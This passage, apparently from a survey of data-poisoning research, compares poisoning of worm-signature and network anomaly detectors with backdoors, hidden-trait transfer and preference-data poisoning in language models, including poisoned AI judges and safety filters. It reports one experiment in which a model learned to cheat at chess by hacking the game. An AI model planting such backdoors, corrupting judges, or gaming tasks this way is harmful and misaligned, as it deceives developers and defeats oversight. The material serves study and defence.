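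Some of the assumptions favour the defender. All the labels are correct, the algorithm may use any type of signature, and the attacker cannot change the true signature while the algorithm is learning. The algorithm therefore reaches the right answer eventually. Venkataraman and colleagues noted that it might never get there if the attacker could change the exploit. The assumption favouring the attacker is that good lookalikes exist for every critical token. They expected this to hold for algorithms that rely on traffic statistics, because so many patterns are rare in ordinary traffic.

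The bounds are weaker when the worm differs clearly from normal traffic and the algorithm only has to classify worms and regularly occurring traffic correctly. Let *d* be the fraction of the critical tokens that appear together in normal traffic. For algorithms that add up weighted tokens, the attacker can force only log *r*/log(1/*d*) mistakes. If half of the critical tokens appear together, the number of mistakes in the example falls from 27 to 7.

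These numbers don't apply to language models. A language model doesn't search for one fixed combination of tokens, and its developer doesn't learn the right answer after each mistake.

### From red herrings to triggers

In both red herring attacks and backdoors, the learner comes to rely on a feature that the attacker controls. Polygraph learns to require the red herring before it flags a flow as a worm, so the attacker can evade detection by leaving it out of later worms. A backdoored model produces the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present. Testing on past data reveals neither problem, because the old worms contain the red herrings and ordinary test questions don't contain the trigger.

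Red herrings and backdoors differ in how long they last. When a worm gets past Polygraph by leaving out a red herring, that copy may end up in the suspicious pool, which would remove the string from the next signature. Using a backdoor's trigger doesn't weaken it, so the backdoor can work repeatedly until the developer discovers it and retrains the model.

The first well-known backdoors in neural networks date from 2017. In *BadNets*, Tianyu Gu and colleagues trained image classifiers that misread a stop sign when it carried a small sticker. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues planted backdoors in face recognition systems without knowing the model or its training data. Their co-author Dawn Song had also worked on *Paragraph* and the 2008 bounds.

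Chen and colleagues made a pattern act as a trigger with about 50 poisoned pictures in a training set of some 600,000, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. A person wearing a particular pair of reading glasses, for example, could pass for someone with access to a building. When the trigger was a single image, five poisoned pictures were enough. They contrasted these numbers with earlier work, which had often assumed that the attacker controlled a large share of the data, such as 20%.

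The poisoned pictures were labelled with the name of the person the attacker wanted to impersonate, so a careful check of the labels could have exposed them. Within about a year, other researchers had found ways to poison image classifiers with correctly labelled pictures. Alexander Turner, Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Madry made pictures harder for a network to recognise, then added a trigger and kept the true label. The network learned to rely on the trigger because that was the easiest way to get the label right.

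### True labels in instruction tuning

Wan, Wallace and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). They wanted to make a model judge any text positively if it mentioned a chosen phrase, and their main example was "James Bond". A model poisoned this way might classify a threatening comment as harmless because it mentioned James Bond.

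They fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets for judging sentiment or detecting abusive language. They took about 500 examples from each dataset and put poison in five of the datasets. They then tested the models on thirteen other tasks, using negative texts that contained the phrase. In the version with false labels, the poison was negative texts marked as positive. With 100 of these, or about 2% of the training data, the model misclassified 92.8% of the test texts. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not change.

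In the clean-label version, the poison consisted of positive texts with the correct label. Obviously positive texts teach a model little, because it can already predict the label from the other words. Wan and colleagues illustrated this with a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word. One training step raises the weight of the phrase in proportion to *x*(1 − *q*), where *x* is the number of times the phrase occurs and *q* is the probability that the model already gives to the correct label. For a sentence that praises James Bond once, with *q* = 0.92, the product is 0.08. For a clumsy but positive sentence that names him three times, with *q* = 0.22, it is 2.34, about 29 times as much. Wan and colleagues therefore searched existing datasets for positive texts that a model misclassified as negative.

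Using true labels made the attack weaker:

| Poisoned examples | Labels | Negative texts judged positive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | False | 92.8% |
| 100 | True | 55.6% |
| 200 | True | 71.6% |
| 400 | True | 77.6% |

Correctly labelled examples were less effective than falsely labelled ones, even when the attack used four times as many, and fewer than 100 were not effective. The smallest model misclassified only 24.8% of the texts. The search also turned up many negative texts that the original annotators had mislabelled, and the researchers had to remove these by hand. Most of the remaining poison was only marginally positive, so an annotator would accept the labels but might hesitate over some.

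A red herring affects only one worm's signature, whereas this attack spread to tasks that contained no poison. The variety of the poisoned tasks mattered. In another experiment, with false labels, Wan and colleagues tried to ruin a model's answers on any task whenever the phrase appeared. They divided 756 poisoned examples among different numbers of tasks. With two poisoned tasks, inserting the phrase lowered the model's average score on new tasks by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. With 36, the drop was between 42.9 and 46.0 points.

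These were classification tasks, but most instruction examples have free-form answers and no label for an annotator to check. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) therefore used "clean-label" for poisoned examples whose text is meaningful and grammatical. An attacker could, for instance, contribute answers that promote a product. Each answer might be accurate and helpful, so a reviewer could detect the problem only by noticing a pattern across many answers.

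### Traits hidden in harmless data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described training data in which even a careful reader would find nothing suspicious. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises and repeats the experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names cats. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found that it could also pass on harmful tendencies.

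Developers often train models on text written by other models, so a trait could spread this way without any attacker, though an attacker could also publish such data deliberately. Newsome and colleagues and Wan and colleagues used correctly labelled examples that at least contained a string or phrase a defender could look for. In the number lists, the teacher's preference only slightly changes which numbers appear.

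Cloud and colleagues attributed the transfer to the student's similarity to the teacher. If both models start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers can also move it towards the teacher's other traits. In their experiments, a preference did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to Qwen, an unrelated model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. After training on numbers from an OLMo model with a preference for cats, Qwen chose cats in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0% before. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concluded that transfer requires the two models to have the same initial weights.

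A larger set of experiments contradicts that conclusion, at least for small models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students, varying the initial weights, pretraining data, model size and architecture. They compared each student with controls trained on unbiased numbers and counted how many students exceeded every control.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
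|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models is therefore possible but usually very weak, and experiments with only a few pairs of models could easily miss it. For number lists, an attacker would still do much better with a teacher built from the same model the victim plans to fine-tune. This is easy when the victim uses an open model, since anyone can download a copy.

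Tang and colleagues also tested whether the signal lies in the order of the numbers or in how often each appears. They took lists from an unbiased model and replaced the numbers with random ones, drawn to match the biased teacher's frequencies. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In some models, then, number frequencies alone can transfer much of the preference. In earlier experiments with chat models, similar changes to the numbers largely eliminated the effect.

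Subliminal learning also depends on the details of fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues studied LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Transfer was strongest with an add-on of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A Qwen student trained and tested with the same prompt chose wolves in 50.4% of answers. Without the prompt at test time, the same student chose them in 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. They concluded that the effect is too fragile to be a stable channel for passing on behaviour. But Tang and colleagues produced transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so developers can't rely on full fine-tuning to prevent it.

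Ordinary text may pass a hidden preference between models more dependably than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while answering everyday requests as briefly as possible. They removed every answer that a list of about 100 text patterns or a language model flagged as referring to the target or favouring it. The remaining answers looked like training data for concise replies, such as one describing an API as "a software intermediary". Models from other families still picked up the preference from this data. With data from Google's Gemma 3, the attack promoting Reagan succeeded on 74% of test questions in a Llama model and 96% in a Qwen model, but only 6% in Gemma 4. All the models scored zero after training on clean data.

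Most of these datasets contained only poisoned examples. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean ones, the attack's success depended on the fraction that was poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 was about as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that backdoors needed a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, whatever the dataset's size. This difference fits the explanation that clean data dilutes poison when no trigger separates the two. An attacker who can contribute only a tiny share of a large dataset would probably achieve little with this method.

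*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) found that a teacher model could pass on a preference through faithful paraphrases of other people's text, even text that expressed the opposite preference. An attacker may not need to write anything. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes Logit-Linear Selection, a method that picks out existing preference data that agrees with a biased teacher. Wan and colleagues had also built their clean-label poison by selecting existing texts, but every text they chose contained the trigger phrase.

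Researchers have since found that more than simple preferences can pass between models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student of the same base model on the teacher's number lists, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names that the teacher had seen, and for none with men's names. In another experiment, a student learned from number lists to cheat at chess by hacking the game. It tried to do so in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

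In both of those experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which contain much more information than the finished text. Someone who posts text online or contributes it to a dataset cannot normally supply those probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues did transfer one skill through text alone. They trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests, and fine-tuned a student on the answers. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

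## Poisoning the labelling step

Polygraph relies on a separate classifier to sort its training flows, and many chatbots learn from a reward model that grades far more answers than people could read. In both cases, the learner treats another component's output as correct, so an attacker can corrupt the learner by causing that component to mislabel the data.

### Fake flows in the suspicious pool

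Newsome and colleagues had allowed for accidental mistakes by Polygraph's classifier. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006), Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues considered a worm designed to cause such mistakes. Each time the worm attacks a machine, it also sends that machine a harmless fake flow.

The fake flow ends up in the suspicious pool with the worm. A honeypot records both because both are sent to it. A classifier that looks for scanning, like Autograph's, treats everything from the infected machine as suspicious. A classifier that compares byte frequencies finds nearly the same frequencies in both flows, because most of the fake is a scrambled copy of the worm.

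The fake keeps the ordinary parts of a web request but lacks the bytes that the exploit needs. It also shares a few random strings with the worm copy it accompanies. In the experiments, each pair shared its own two five-byte strings.

Suppose the pool holds three worm copies and a fake of each. Polygraph repeatedly merges the two groups whose joint signature would match the fewest innocuous flows. Two worm copies share the two address bytes that the exploit needs, which occurred in 7 of 100,459 innocuous flows. A worm copy and its own fake share ten random bytes, which probably occur in none, because ten bytes are generally less likely than two to all match by chance. Polygraph therefore pairs each worm copy with its fake.

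Any further merger would leave only strings that most web requests contain, so the grouping stops there. A signature from one of these pairs would match a worm copy that Polygraph already has and miss later copies. The algorithm greedily takes the best merger at each step and never undoes one. Searching all possible groupings might recover the three worms but would take far more computation.

Polygraph's Bayes signature doesn't depend on grouping, so Perdisci and colleagues attacked it by filling the fakes with fragments of strings that are fairly common in legitimate traffic. "Firefox/0.10.1", for instance, appeared in 12.2% of the requests they sampled, and it contains six overlapping fragments of nine characters. These fragments are more common in the poisoned pool than in normal traffic, so each gets a positive score. A request from a real Firefox user contains all six and can outscore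 the worm.

With two such strings and one fake per worm copy, the highest threshold that still caught the worm also blocked 11.74% of innocuous flows. Any higher threshold missed every copy. The Correlated Outlier attack exploits the same weakness but requires the worm itself to carry the borrowed strings.

### Random and crafted noise

Newsome and colleagues had found that the Bayes signature tolerated up to 80% noise. One fake per worm copy makes the pool 50% noise, and two make it 67%, both below that limit. Perdisci and colleagues could not obtain Polygraph's code, so they rebuilt the system from its published description and ran the attack with two sets of borrowed strings. They counted a Bayes signature as defeated if it could not catch the worm without matching more than 1% of innocuous traffic.

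| Signature defeated | Set 1, 50% noise | Set 1, 67% noise | Set 2, 50% noise | Set 2, 67% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Conjunction with tokens in a fixed order | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three in the same run | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

"Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection" concluded that 50% crafted noise could prevent Polygraph from generating useful signatures most of the time. This is true of the Bayes signature, which had withstood 80% random noise, but at least one of Polygraph's three signature types still worked in more than half of the runs with 50% crafted noise.

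Randomly chosen ordinary requests share little with the worm except what all web requests have in common, so they rarely produce a pattern that Polygraph might choose over the real one. Perdisci and colleagues designed their noise around the rules Polygraph uses to choose patterns. A system's tolerance of random noise is therefore poor evidence that it will tolerate noise designed by an attacker.

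Perdisci and colleagues doubted that filtering out the borrowed strings would work, because a worm can choose from hundreds of them and keep changing its choice. The more basic remedy is a classifier that the worm cannot mislead. Taint analysis, for example, should reject the fakes because they never take control of a server. Perdisci and colleagues left such methods out of their study because they considered them largely limited to worms that attack applications rather than operating systems.

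### Corrupting a reward model

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so preference training has to work despite many inconsistent labels. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a rater who deliberately mislabels answers to plant a backdoor. The backdoor would make the finished chatbot comply with any harmful request that contains a trigger.

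They simulated this with a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 conversations, in each of which a rater had chosen the less harmful of two answers. They added the trigger to the prompt in a random share of the conversations and swapped the labels, so the more harmful answer counted as the better one. The simulated rater could write prompts and choose between answers, but could not write the answers.

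They then trained reward models on the data and measured how often each one gave the safer answer the higher score. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Poison fraction | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

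With 0.5% of the ratings (about 212) poisoned, the reward model scored the more harmful answer higher more than half the time when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary conversations did not fall.

Corrupting the chatbot itself took about ten times as many poisoned ratings. Rando and Tramèr used the poisoned reward models to train chatbots with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The backdoor appeared in the finished chatbots only when about 5% of the ratings were poisoned, a share the researchers thought might be impractical for a real attacker.

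Poisoning 3% of the prompts was enough when the researchers trained for two passes through the prompts instead of one. It was also enough when all the poison concerned a single topic, murder, although the backdoor then worked mainly on that topic. Two passes at 3% expose the chatbot to more poisoned prompts than one pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. The researchers inferred that the fraction mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts seen. However, the second pass repeated the same prompts, which may not have the same effect as adding different ones.

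### When a second stage passes poison on

The second training stage weakened this attack because the chatbot writes the answers itself, outside the attacker's control. A corrupted reward model can reinforce a harmful answer only if the chatbot produces one. The trigger also has to appear in the prompts. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer would reuse the raters' prompts for reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's researchers had suggested. If the developer used fresh prompts from a trusted source, the trigger would be absent and the reward model's flaw would probably never affect the chatbot.

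When the poison did get through, however, adding reinforcement learning to the training gave chatbots a backdoor that worked on new topics. Chatbots that had only imitated the preferred answers in the poisoned data did not learn such a general backdoor, even when 10% of the data was poisoned.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-Venom* that a second stage can also amplify a small amount of poison. Their attack, which used no trigger, was meant to make a model mention a target, such as Coca Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. They added poisoned comparisons amounting to 1% of a dataset built from Reddit votes and 4.6% of Anthropic's helpfulness data. They also poisoned the examples for the initial fine-tuning, so the model could already produce some of the answers they wanted.

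They then used best-of-N, in which the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the winners. An attack counted as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted increased and appeared in at least 10% of answers. After three rounds, it had succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset. In ten of the twelve favourable cases, the mentions appeared in at least 95% of answers. Unfavourable mentions were harder to plant, and in five cases they stayed at 3% or less.

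The effect of choosing among many answers explains how a small bias can grow so quickly. If a model mentions the target in 5.3% of its answers, the chance that at least one of 32 answers does so is

1 − 0.947³² ≈ 82%.

A reward model that always picks such an answer would therefore put the target in 82% of the next round's training examples. If the model's initial rate were 0.5%, the figure would be 15%. These figures assume, for simplicity, that a mention is equally likely for every prompt. In the experiments, every attack succeeded when the model's initial rate was above 5.3%.

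With one exception, successful attacks also needed a reward model that preferred the poisoned answer to the original best answer at least 82.8% of the time. When Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among a poisoned model's answers, it picked few that mentioned the target until most of the answers did. They therefore suggested taking fine-tuning data and reward-model data from different sources, so that one attacker is less likely to poison both.

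Polygraph's grouping step was also supposed to limit the damage from bad labels. It could separate the worm from random noise, but the fakes were designed to make it group samples incorrectly.

### Training directly on comparisons

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) attacked direct preference optimisation (DPO) by poisoning randomly chosen conversations from the same Anthropic dataset. They needed to poison 4–5% of the data, about as much as with PPO, even though DPO skips the reward model.

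Careful selection reduced this to about 0.5%. The researchers first trained a model on clean data and looked for the comparisons in which it most strongly favoured the right answer. They then added the trigger to those prompts and swapped their labels. To measure the effect on Llama 2, they had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the results were:

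| Poison fraction | Randomly chosen | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Selected poison was about as effective at 0.5% as random poison at 4%. As with Polygraph, a test with random poison would have made the system look much safer than it was. Rando and Tramèr had also tried selecting the most harmful conversations as poison, but this helped little. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two levels of training, first the reward model and then the chatbot, give some protection against efficient selection.

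A real attacker would struggle to copy this method because it requires the clean data and a similar model. The best comparisons to poison for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral and Gemma. The attack was also harder without a trigger. It then had to poison a selected 25% of the comparisons to match the effect of poisoning 50% at random, and the researchers considered even 25% impractical.

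Models differ greatly in how easily they learn from poisoned comparisons. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 models of up to 32 billion parameters to mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or Donald Trump, after a trigger phrase. When 3% of the comparisons were poisoned, the average increase in mentions ranged from 0.7 to 81.9 percentage points across models. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others.

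Fu and colleagues also tested whether methods designed for noisy ratings would help. They attacked Llama 2 under each of five training methods and measured how much the quality of its answers dropped when the trigger was present. The average drop was 30.0 points with ordinary DPO and 28.6 with rDPO, a version designed to tolerate wrong labels. Another method, IPO, did somewhat better, at 22.7. The test covered only one model, but it suggests that correcting for scattered mistakes gives little protection when the mistakes all share a trigger.

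A developer who judges a dataset by benchmark scores may even choose the poisoned version. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers trained two models with DPO on data containing 10% poisoned comparisons. A trigger made the models express negative views of AI more often, while their scores on a standard benchmark still improved.

### Searching for a planted trigger

If ordinary tests cannot reveal a backdoor, a defender might search for the trigger. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to do this. The organisers planted a different trigger in each of five Llama 2 chatbots by poisoning 25% of the preference data. Contestants had to find short strings that made the chatbots' answers as harmful as possible, as scored by a clean reward model.

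None of the 12 valid entries did better overall than the planted triggers. Only two submitted strings, both for the same model, produced more harmful answers than that model's planted trigger, and the more effective string shared no tokens with that trigger. One contestant recovered one planted trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark.

A real defender would have a much harder task. The contestants knew that every model had a backdoor, the poison fraction was very high, and the organisers gave hints about the triggers. The two best entries also relied on comparing the five models, which all came from the same base model. A model represents each token numerically, and the tokens in a trigger tended to have unusual representations in the model poisoned with it. Rando and colleagues acknowledged that defenders are unlikely to have several such models to compare.

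Finding the exact trigger may not be enough to stop an attack either. Fu and colleagues poisoned prompts that gave the current year as 2024 or 2025 and left those for 2022 and 2023 clean. After training, Llama 3's helpfulness score was about 63 for the earlier years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was also low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and 32, although neither year had appeared in training. If a defender had blocked only the two planted years, 2026 and 2027 would still have triggered the attack.

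### Votes from ordinary users

Some developers also train models on their users' votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what a single user could do with only prompts and votes. The simulated attacker wrote prompts that sometimes drew a false answer from the model, then upvoted the false answers and downvoted the true ones. The researchers mixed this feedback with ordinary ratings and trained a small model on it, mainly with KTO, a method that learns from individual upvotes and downvotes.

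One false claim was that an invented animal called a "wag" exists. When 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned, the model chose such false claims in 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%, depending on how the attacker worded the prompts. In a separate test with false financial news, adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 clean ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues concluded that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, probably because ordinary feedback on other subjects does little to contradict a planted claim.

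Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it would be in normal use. On open questions, the model did not repeat the false claims even when 2,000 of its 5,000 training examples were poisoned. When 5,000 of 10,000 were poisoned, it repeated them in 16% of answers. The attack was also much weaker when the model was trained with DPO. That model gave the false claim in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones.

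Insecure code was easier to plant. With only 200 poisoned examples, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of the programs it wrote. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to make it accept a new fact. This fits the results of Baumgärtner and colleagues, whose attacks also worked best when the model already produced some of the answers the attacker wanted.

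### AI models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters to compare other models, label preference data or screen requests for safety. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in one such model, a judge that scores answers from 1 to 5. They also trained a second model to include the backdoor's trigger in every answer. With 1% of the judge's training data poisoned, the second model's average score rose from 1.4 to 4.6.

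That result assumes an attacker with full control over the judge's training data. With 10% poison and a rare word as the trigger, Tong and colleagues compared three levels of access:

| What the attacker controls | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| The text of some examples | 1.31 | 2.33 |
| The text and its label | 1.35 | 2.96 |
| The text, its label and which examples to poison | 1.51 | 4.90 |

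The first level represents someone who publishes text and hopes a developer will collect it, and the second represents a dishonest rater. The first attacker gained nothing when the trigger was a writing style or sentence structure instead of a rare word. Averaging the weights of two poisoned judges removed most of the effect, reducing the score from 4.90 to 1.62.

A poisoned judge can also let harmful requests through. Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data of a small safety filter. The filter then classified unsafe requests containing the trigger as safe 82.9% of the time, up from 45.0% before the attack.

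An attacker may be able to bias a judge without touching its training data. The review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed a judge's preferences just by rewording its rubric, the written criteria it uses for grading. The bias carried over into models trained by DPO on the judge's choices. A developer could inspect every prompt and answer in such a dataset and find nothing wrong, because only the choices between the answers are biased.

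## Gradual poisoning and repeated retraining

A detector that keeps learning from live traffic usually discards whatever it flags as abnormal, so an attacker cannot change what it accepts by much in one step. But the attacker can send data that the detector only just accepts, wait for it to learn from that data, and then send something slightly more extreme. How far the attacker can shift the detector this way depends on how much old data it keeps and how much of the new data the attacker supplies.

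### How far accepted poison can move a mean

The effect of gradual poisoning can be calculated for a detector that averages its training points. Such a detector treats a new point as normal if it lies within a fixed radius *r* of the mean, also called the centroid. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a version that updates the mean after every point it accepts.

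The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious point outside the radius, so they must move the centre towards it. The detector rejects any poison further than *r* from the current centre, and poison closer than *r* moves the centre less. The best choice is therefore always a point at distance *r* in the direction of the malicious point. Each accepted point moves the centre a little, so the next one can lie slightly closer to the malicious point.

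Suppose the detector starts with *n* clean points and never discards anything. After the *k*-th attack point it holds *n* + *k* points, so that point moves the mean by *r*/(*n* + *k*). Measured in radii, the total shift after *i* attack points is

1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*) ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had already shown in 2006 that, in this case, the number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance the centre moves. Moving it by *D* radii takes at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) points, where *n* is the number the detector started with. If it started with 1,000 points, a shift of three radii takes about 19,000. Poison added late has little effect because it is averaged with so many earlier points.

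For the same reason, a detector that keeps everything is slow to adapt when legitimate traffic changes. The usual alternative is a training window of fixed size *n*, in which each new point displaces an old one. In the simplest version that Kloft and Laskov studied, the new point replaces one average point, so its weight is always 1/*n*. Each attack point then moves the centre by *r*/*n*, and *i* attack points move it by *i*/*n* radii. A shift of 3*r* now takes only 3*n* points. The result is the same on average if the detector drops a random point. Dropping the point most similar to the new one preserves more variety, but in simulations the shift still grew in proportion to the number of attack points.

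Both calculations assume that all the new data comes from the attacker. If the attacker supplies only a fraction *ν*, legitimate points keep pulling the centre back. When the centre has already moved by *D* radii, the next point moves it on average by a further

[*ν* − (1 − *ν*)*D*]/*n* radii.

The first term is the attacker's push and the second is the pull of the clean points. They balance when *D* = *ν*/(1 − *ν*), and the expected shift never exceeds this value. An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. To move it 3*r* on average, they would need to control 75% of the traffic.

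These results assume that the attacker knows the detector, its data and its current state, and can add points but not change existing ones. They also assume that legitimate traffic doesn't drift. The last result also assumes that the average of the legitimate traffic stays at the original centre, that all of this traffic lies within *r* of that centre, and that the detector keeps learning from it even after the detector's centre has moved away.

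That last assumption is unrealistic for large shifts. If the centre had moved by 3*r*, all the original traffic would lie outside the radius. The detector would flag every legitimate request and learn from none of them. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analysed a detector that learns only from points it accepts, but returns to a safe version and stops updating if its false positive rate exceeds a limit *α*. The greatest expected shift is then

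(*ν* + *α*(1 − *ν*))/((1 − *ν*)(1 − *α*)).

With 5% of the traffic and a false positive limit of 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, hardly more than before.

### How far an attacker needs to go

Real attackers may need a much smaller shift than the 3*r* in the example. Kloft and Laskov trained a detector on web requests recorded at a German research institute and set the radius so that it flagged 0.1% of normal requests. The 20 kinds of exploit they tested lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary, partly because the researchers had made everything except the malicious content resemble ordinary requests.

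The formulas give the following requirements for those distances and for two larger ones:

| Shift needed | Attack points if all data is kept | Attack points with a window of *n* | Share of traffic needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.058*r* | 0.060*n* | 0.058*n* | 5.5% |
| 0.179*r* | 0.196*n* | 0.179*n* | 15.2% |
| *r* | 1.7*n* | *n* | 50% |
| 3*r* | 19.1*n* | 3*n* | 75% |

Keeping all the data would have made almost no difference against the real exploits, because it protects against large shifts and these attacks needed only small ones. Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic helps more. When Kloft and Laskov simulated an attack for the exploit that needed 15.2% of the traffic, it failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. They thought that supplying so much traffic could take a lot of resources on a busy site, but might not on a quiet one.

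### The Boiling Frog attack

Rubinstein and colleagues studied gradual poisoning of a detector that watches traffic volumes across a whole network. Their data came from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes. The network recorded the traffic volume on each of 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 sets of measurements a week.

Volumes on different links tend to rise and fall together. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. In Abilene, four directions were enough to describe most normal variation. The detector splits each new set of measurements *y* into a part that lies along these four directions and a remainder *y*ₐ. It raises an alarm if the squared length of the remainder, ‖*y*ₐ‖², exceeds a threshold.

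The attacker in this study wants to flood a victim with traffic from one node to another without setting off the alarm. During the training week, they send varying amounts of junk traffic, called chaff, along the same route. Because PCA bases its normal patterns on variation in the traffic, the chaff tilts one of those patterns towards that route. When the flood comes, more of it fits the normal patterns, so less is left over to set off the alarm. The more effective of the two methods in the 2008 study sent extra chaff when the link was already busy, so the attacker needed to know the traffic on only one link.

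The detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data. When chaff increased average traffic on the affected links by 4%, the detector missed twice as many, and with a 10% increase, it missed 24%. In their 2009 paper, Rubinstein and colleagues reported slightly different figures for the 10% increase, with the miss rate rising from 3.67% to 28%. A 28% chance of evading detection may be good enough for an attacker, who can try again later.

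In the Boiling Frog version, the attacker spreads the poisoning over several weeks, starting with very little chaff and sending more each week. The detector's owner retrains it every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing everything the detector flagged. Each poisoned detector tolerates more variation on the route than the one before, so it lets more chaff into the next training set.

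When traffic on the affected links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. The faster attack was easier to notice at first, because the detector rejected a relatively large share of the chaff during the first month. At growth rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, it rejected only about 5% of the chaff.

An attacker with only one week needed about 18% extra traffic to evade detection half the time. If increases of 5% a week compound, traffic in the third week is about 16% above normal, not much less than the one-week attack needed. The gradual attack's main advantage is then that each week looks similar to the one before.

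These multi-week results come from artificial traffic. The researchers had six months of real Abilene data, but it changed so much that the detector did not work reliably from one week to the next, even without an attack. They therefore generated weeks of stable traffic that resembled one real week. They argued that stable traffic was an easy case for PCA, so failing there was a serious flaw. Their argument is reasonable, but real changes in traffic might hide the chaff or cancel its effect, so it is uncertain how fast the attack would work on a real network.

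Neural networks can have the same weakness. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* describes attacks on neural-network detectors that protect industrial control systems and are regularly retrained on data from normal operation. An attacker who controlled some sensors could send false readings during training so that the detector would miss a later attack.

### Retraining in language models

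Language model developers also train repeatedly on new data, but usually not in the way these detectors are retrained. They may pretrain another model on old and new web crawls, fine-tune an existing model again, or update a model with feedback from its users.

A growing archive of web crawls resembles the detector that keeps everything. A poisoned page can stay in the archive for years and reach every model trained on it. The page's share of the data falls as the archive grows, but this gives little protection against an attack like the 250-document backdoor. The resemblance to Boiling Frog is weaker, because a new pretraining run normally starts with fresh weights and does not use the previous model to decide which pages look normal. A similar loop could arise if developers used a poisoned model to grade web pages or write training examples for its successor.

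Unlike both detectors, a fine-tuned model can keep a planted behaviour long after the developer has deleted the examples that taught it, because fine-tuning starts from the previous version's weights. Rubinstein and colleagues' detector learned its patterns from scratch each week, so once the attacker stopped, the chaff would soon leave the training data and its effect would end.

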